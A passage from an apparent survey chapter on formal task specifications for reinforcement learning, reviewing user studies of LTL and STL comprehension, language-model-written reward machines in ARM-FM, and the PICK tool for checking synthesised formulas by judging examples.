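| 31 beginners with only a textbook | LTL | 66 | 48 |
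| 24 beginners after a lecture | LTL | 63 | 39 |

The questions differed between groups, so small differences in their results mean little. The symposium attendees did worse than the LTLf students, but they had only 15 minutes at first and no explanation of the logic, while the students had just had a lecture on it. Every group made mistakes more often when writing formulas than when reading them, and specifying a task for a robot requires writing them.

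In the 2022 study, the most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". For a rule such as "whenever red is on, blue is on from then on", some participants required blue only at the moments when red was on. Others wrote a formula that constrained only the first step.

Some participants also mistranslated the sentence "red is on exactly once" as "eventually, red is on and from the next step it is never on again". This formula requires a last time that red is on but allows any number of earlier times.

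A third mistake was the formula "(always red) until not red", which is true exactly when the light is off at the first step. Greenman and colleagues describe it as unsatisfiable, but an agent whose light starts off would satisfy it without doing anything.

Neither study tested SPECTRL, and some of these mistakes can't be made in it. It has no "until" or "next" to misunderstand, and users can't leave out an "always" inside `ensuring`, which covers every state of the trajectory it is attached to. But they can make a mistake much like the one about "exactly once" if they overlook that `reach q; reach p` allows earlier visits to p. They can also attach `ensuring` to the wrong part of a sequence. Only a survey of people writing SPECTRL could show whether the smaller language lowers the overall error rate.

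### How well people spot a bad specification

Someone who didn't write a specification might still check it before training. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with Signal Temporal Logic on 62 people, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. Each saw 30 positions from a simplified capture-the-flag game on a grid, and a specification for the robot's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

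The participants judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time on average. Half the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. The participants tended to answer "valid", and were wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed the robot to lose.

Participants familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also presented some specifications as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants preferred the text but did no better with it, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle.

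Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and none had tested this claim on people.

A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications, this time only as valid or invalid. One group answered directly. The other two had to draw three winning trajectories before calling a specification valid, or one losing trajectory before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, the software rejected any trajectory that broke the specification.

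The group that answered without drawing trajectories was right 62% of the time. The groups that drew them took about twice as long and were right 66% and 67% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Without the software's check, 34% of the trajectories that people drew violated the specification. Three winning trajectories also can't show that a specification is valid, since a fourth might lose.

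One participant imagined a robot that was trying to get caught, and looked for a way it could do so within the rules. This is a good way to check a reward too, because a learning algorithm may find any behaviour that the specification permits. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help find such cases by showing people trajectories that only just satisfy a specification. SPECTRL's quantitative semantics can measure that margin. The robot in the corridor, 0.8 units from the desk, has a value of 0.2, so its trajectory would be among the first shown. But the robot with the glass can satisfy its specification by a wide margin, so this search could miss it.

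### Specifications written by language models

A language model can write the specification for the user. In *ARM-FM* (Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a description of the task and a picture of the environment. It writes a reward machine, Python functions that detect the machine's events, and a short English instruction for each state. The policy receives an encoding of the current instruction, so it can reuse what it has learned about "pick up a blue key" in a new task. A second model criticises each draft over several rounds, or a person can do this instead.

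GPT-4o wrote the specifications for the main experiments. Castanver and colleagues list seven groups of tasks, and in three of them a person had to step in:

- In a grid world where the agent needs a key, the machine had no transition for dropping the key. It would have stayed in the stage for an agent that holds the key. This is a wrong formula in the form of an automaton.
- In a harder grid world, the machine gave too few rewards for the agent to learn from, so it was too coarse. A person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms.
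- In the robot arm tasks, the rewards led the arm to grasp an object and then not move it to the target. A person rescaled the rewards and kept the events.

For the dropped key, the corrected machine gives 0.1 for picking up the key and subtracts 0.1 for losing it. Castanver and colleagues prove that the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward outweighs everything the agent could earn without finishing. Their proof sums the rewards around a loop without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, picking up the key and dropping it one step later is worth 0.1 − 0.099 = 0.001, so the loop's total is slightly positive. A large final reward makes this harmless in practice.

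The agents also received the environment's own reward for finishing the task, so a wrong machine could slow them down, but they still had a correct signal for success. A user who has only an English description doesn't have that signal.

Castanver and colleagues had open-weight models of various sizes write specifications for 1,000 grid tasks without human help, and another language model judged the results. Larger models produced correct specifications more often, and one model was better at writing machines than at writing the code that detects events. The judge can miss errors that it would make itself, and it has only the task description to check the specifications against. Parac and colleagues found errors in only 6 of 120 machines, but their instructions were each one sentence long.

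Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o, but they still can't know a requirement that the user left out. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, therefore want a person to check the result by judging examples instead of formulas. They open with a request to GPT-5 for a text pattern that matches dates written as day, month and year. GPT-5 returned one that allows only 01 to 12 in the first position and up to 31 in the second, which swaps the day and the month.

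The PICK tool starts from several candidate formulas. It finds sequences that some candidates accept and others reject, and shows them in pairs to the user, who marks which ones fit the description. Each answer counts for or against every candidate, and PICK drops a candidate after two votes against it. The user may end up with no candidate at all, which is a useful sign that none of them may be right.

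Prasad and colleagues tested the LTL version on 50 crowdworkers, without assuming they knew LTL. The candidate formulas came from the studies by Greenman and colleagues and included the wrong formulas that trained people had written. The crowdworkers ended with the right formula in 56% of cases, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained participants in the two earlier studies. Most of the gain came from the sentence "red is on exactly once", and the differences on the other two sentences were not significant. The comparison gives PICK an advantage, because the right formula was always among the candidates, while the earlier participants had to write it themselves.

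Judging examples also helps people notice when none of the candidates is correct. In a separate test with text patterns, every candidate for one date format was wrong. Only 26% of people who read the candidates noticed this, but 66–70% of those who judged examples rejected every candidate.

PICK should also work for SPECTRL. It requires software that can compute examples that one formula accepts and another rejects, and finite automata make this possible even though SPECTRL has no "not". The examples would have to be more concrete than those in the LTL test, which showed only which lights were on. If the user sees only that `reach q` is true at step 5, they can't tell that the predicate is wrong, but a map showing the robot in the corridor would reveal the error.
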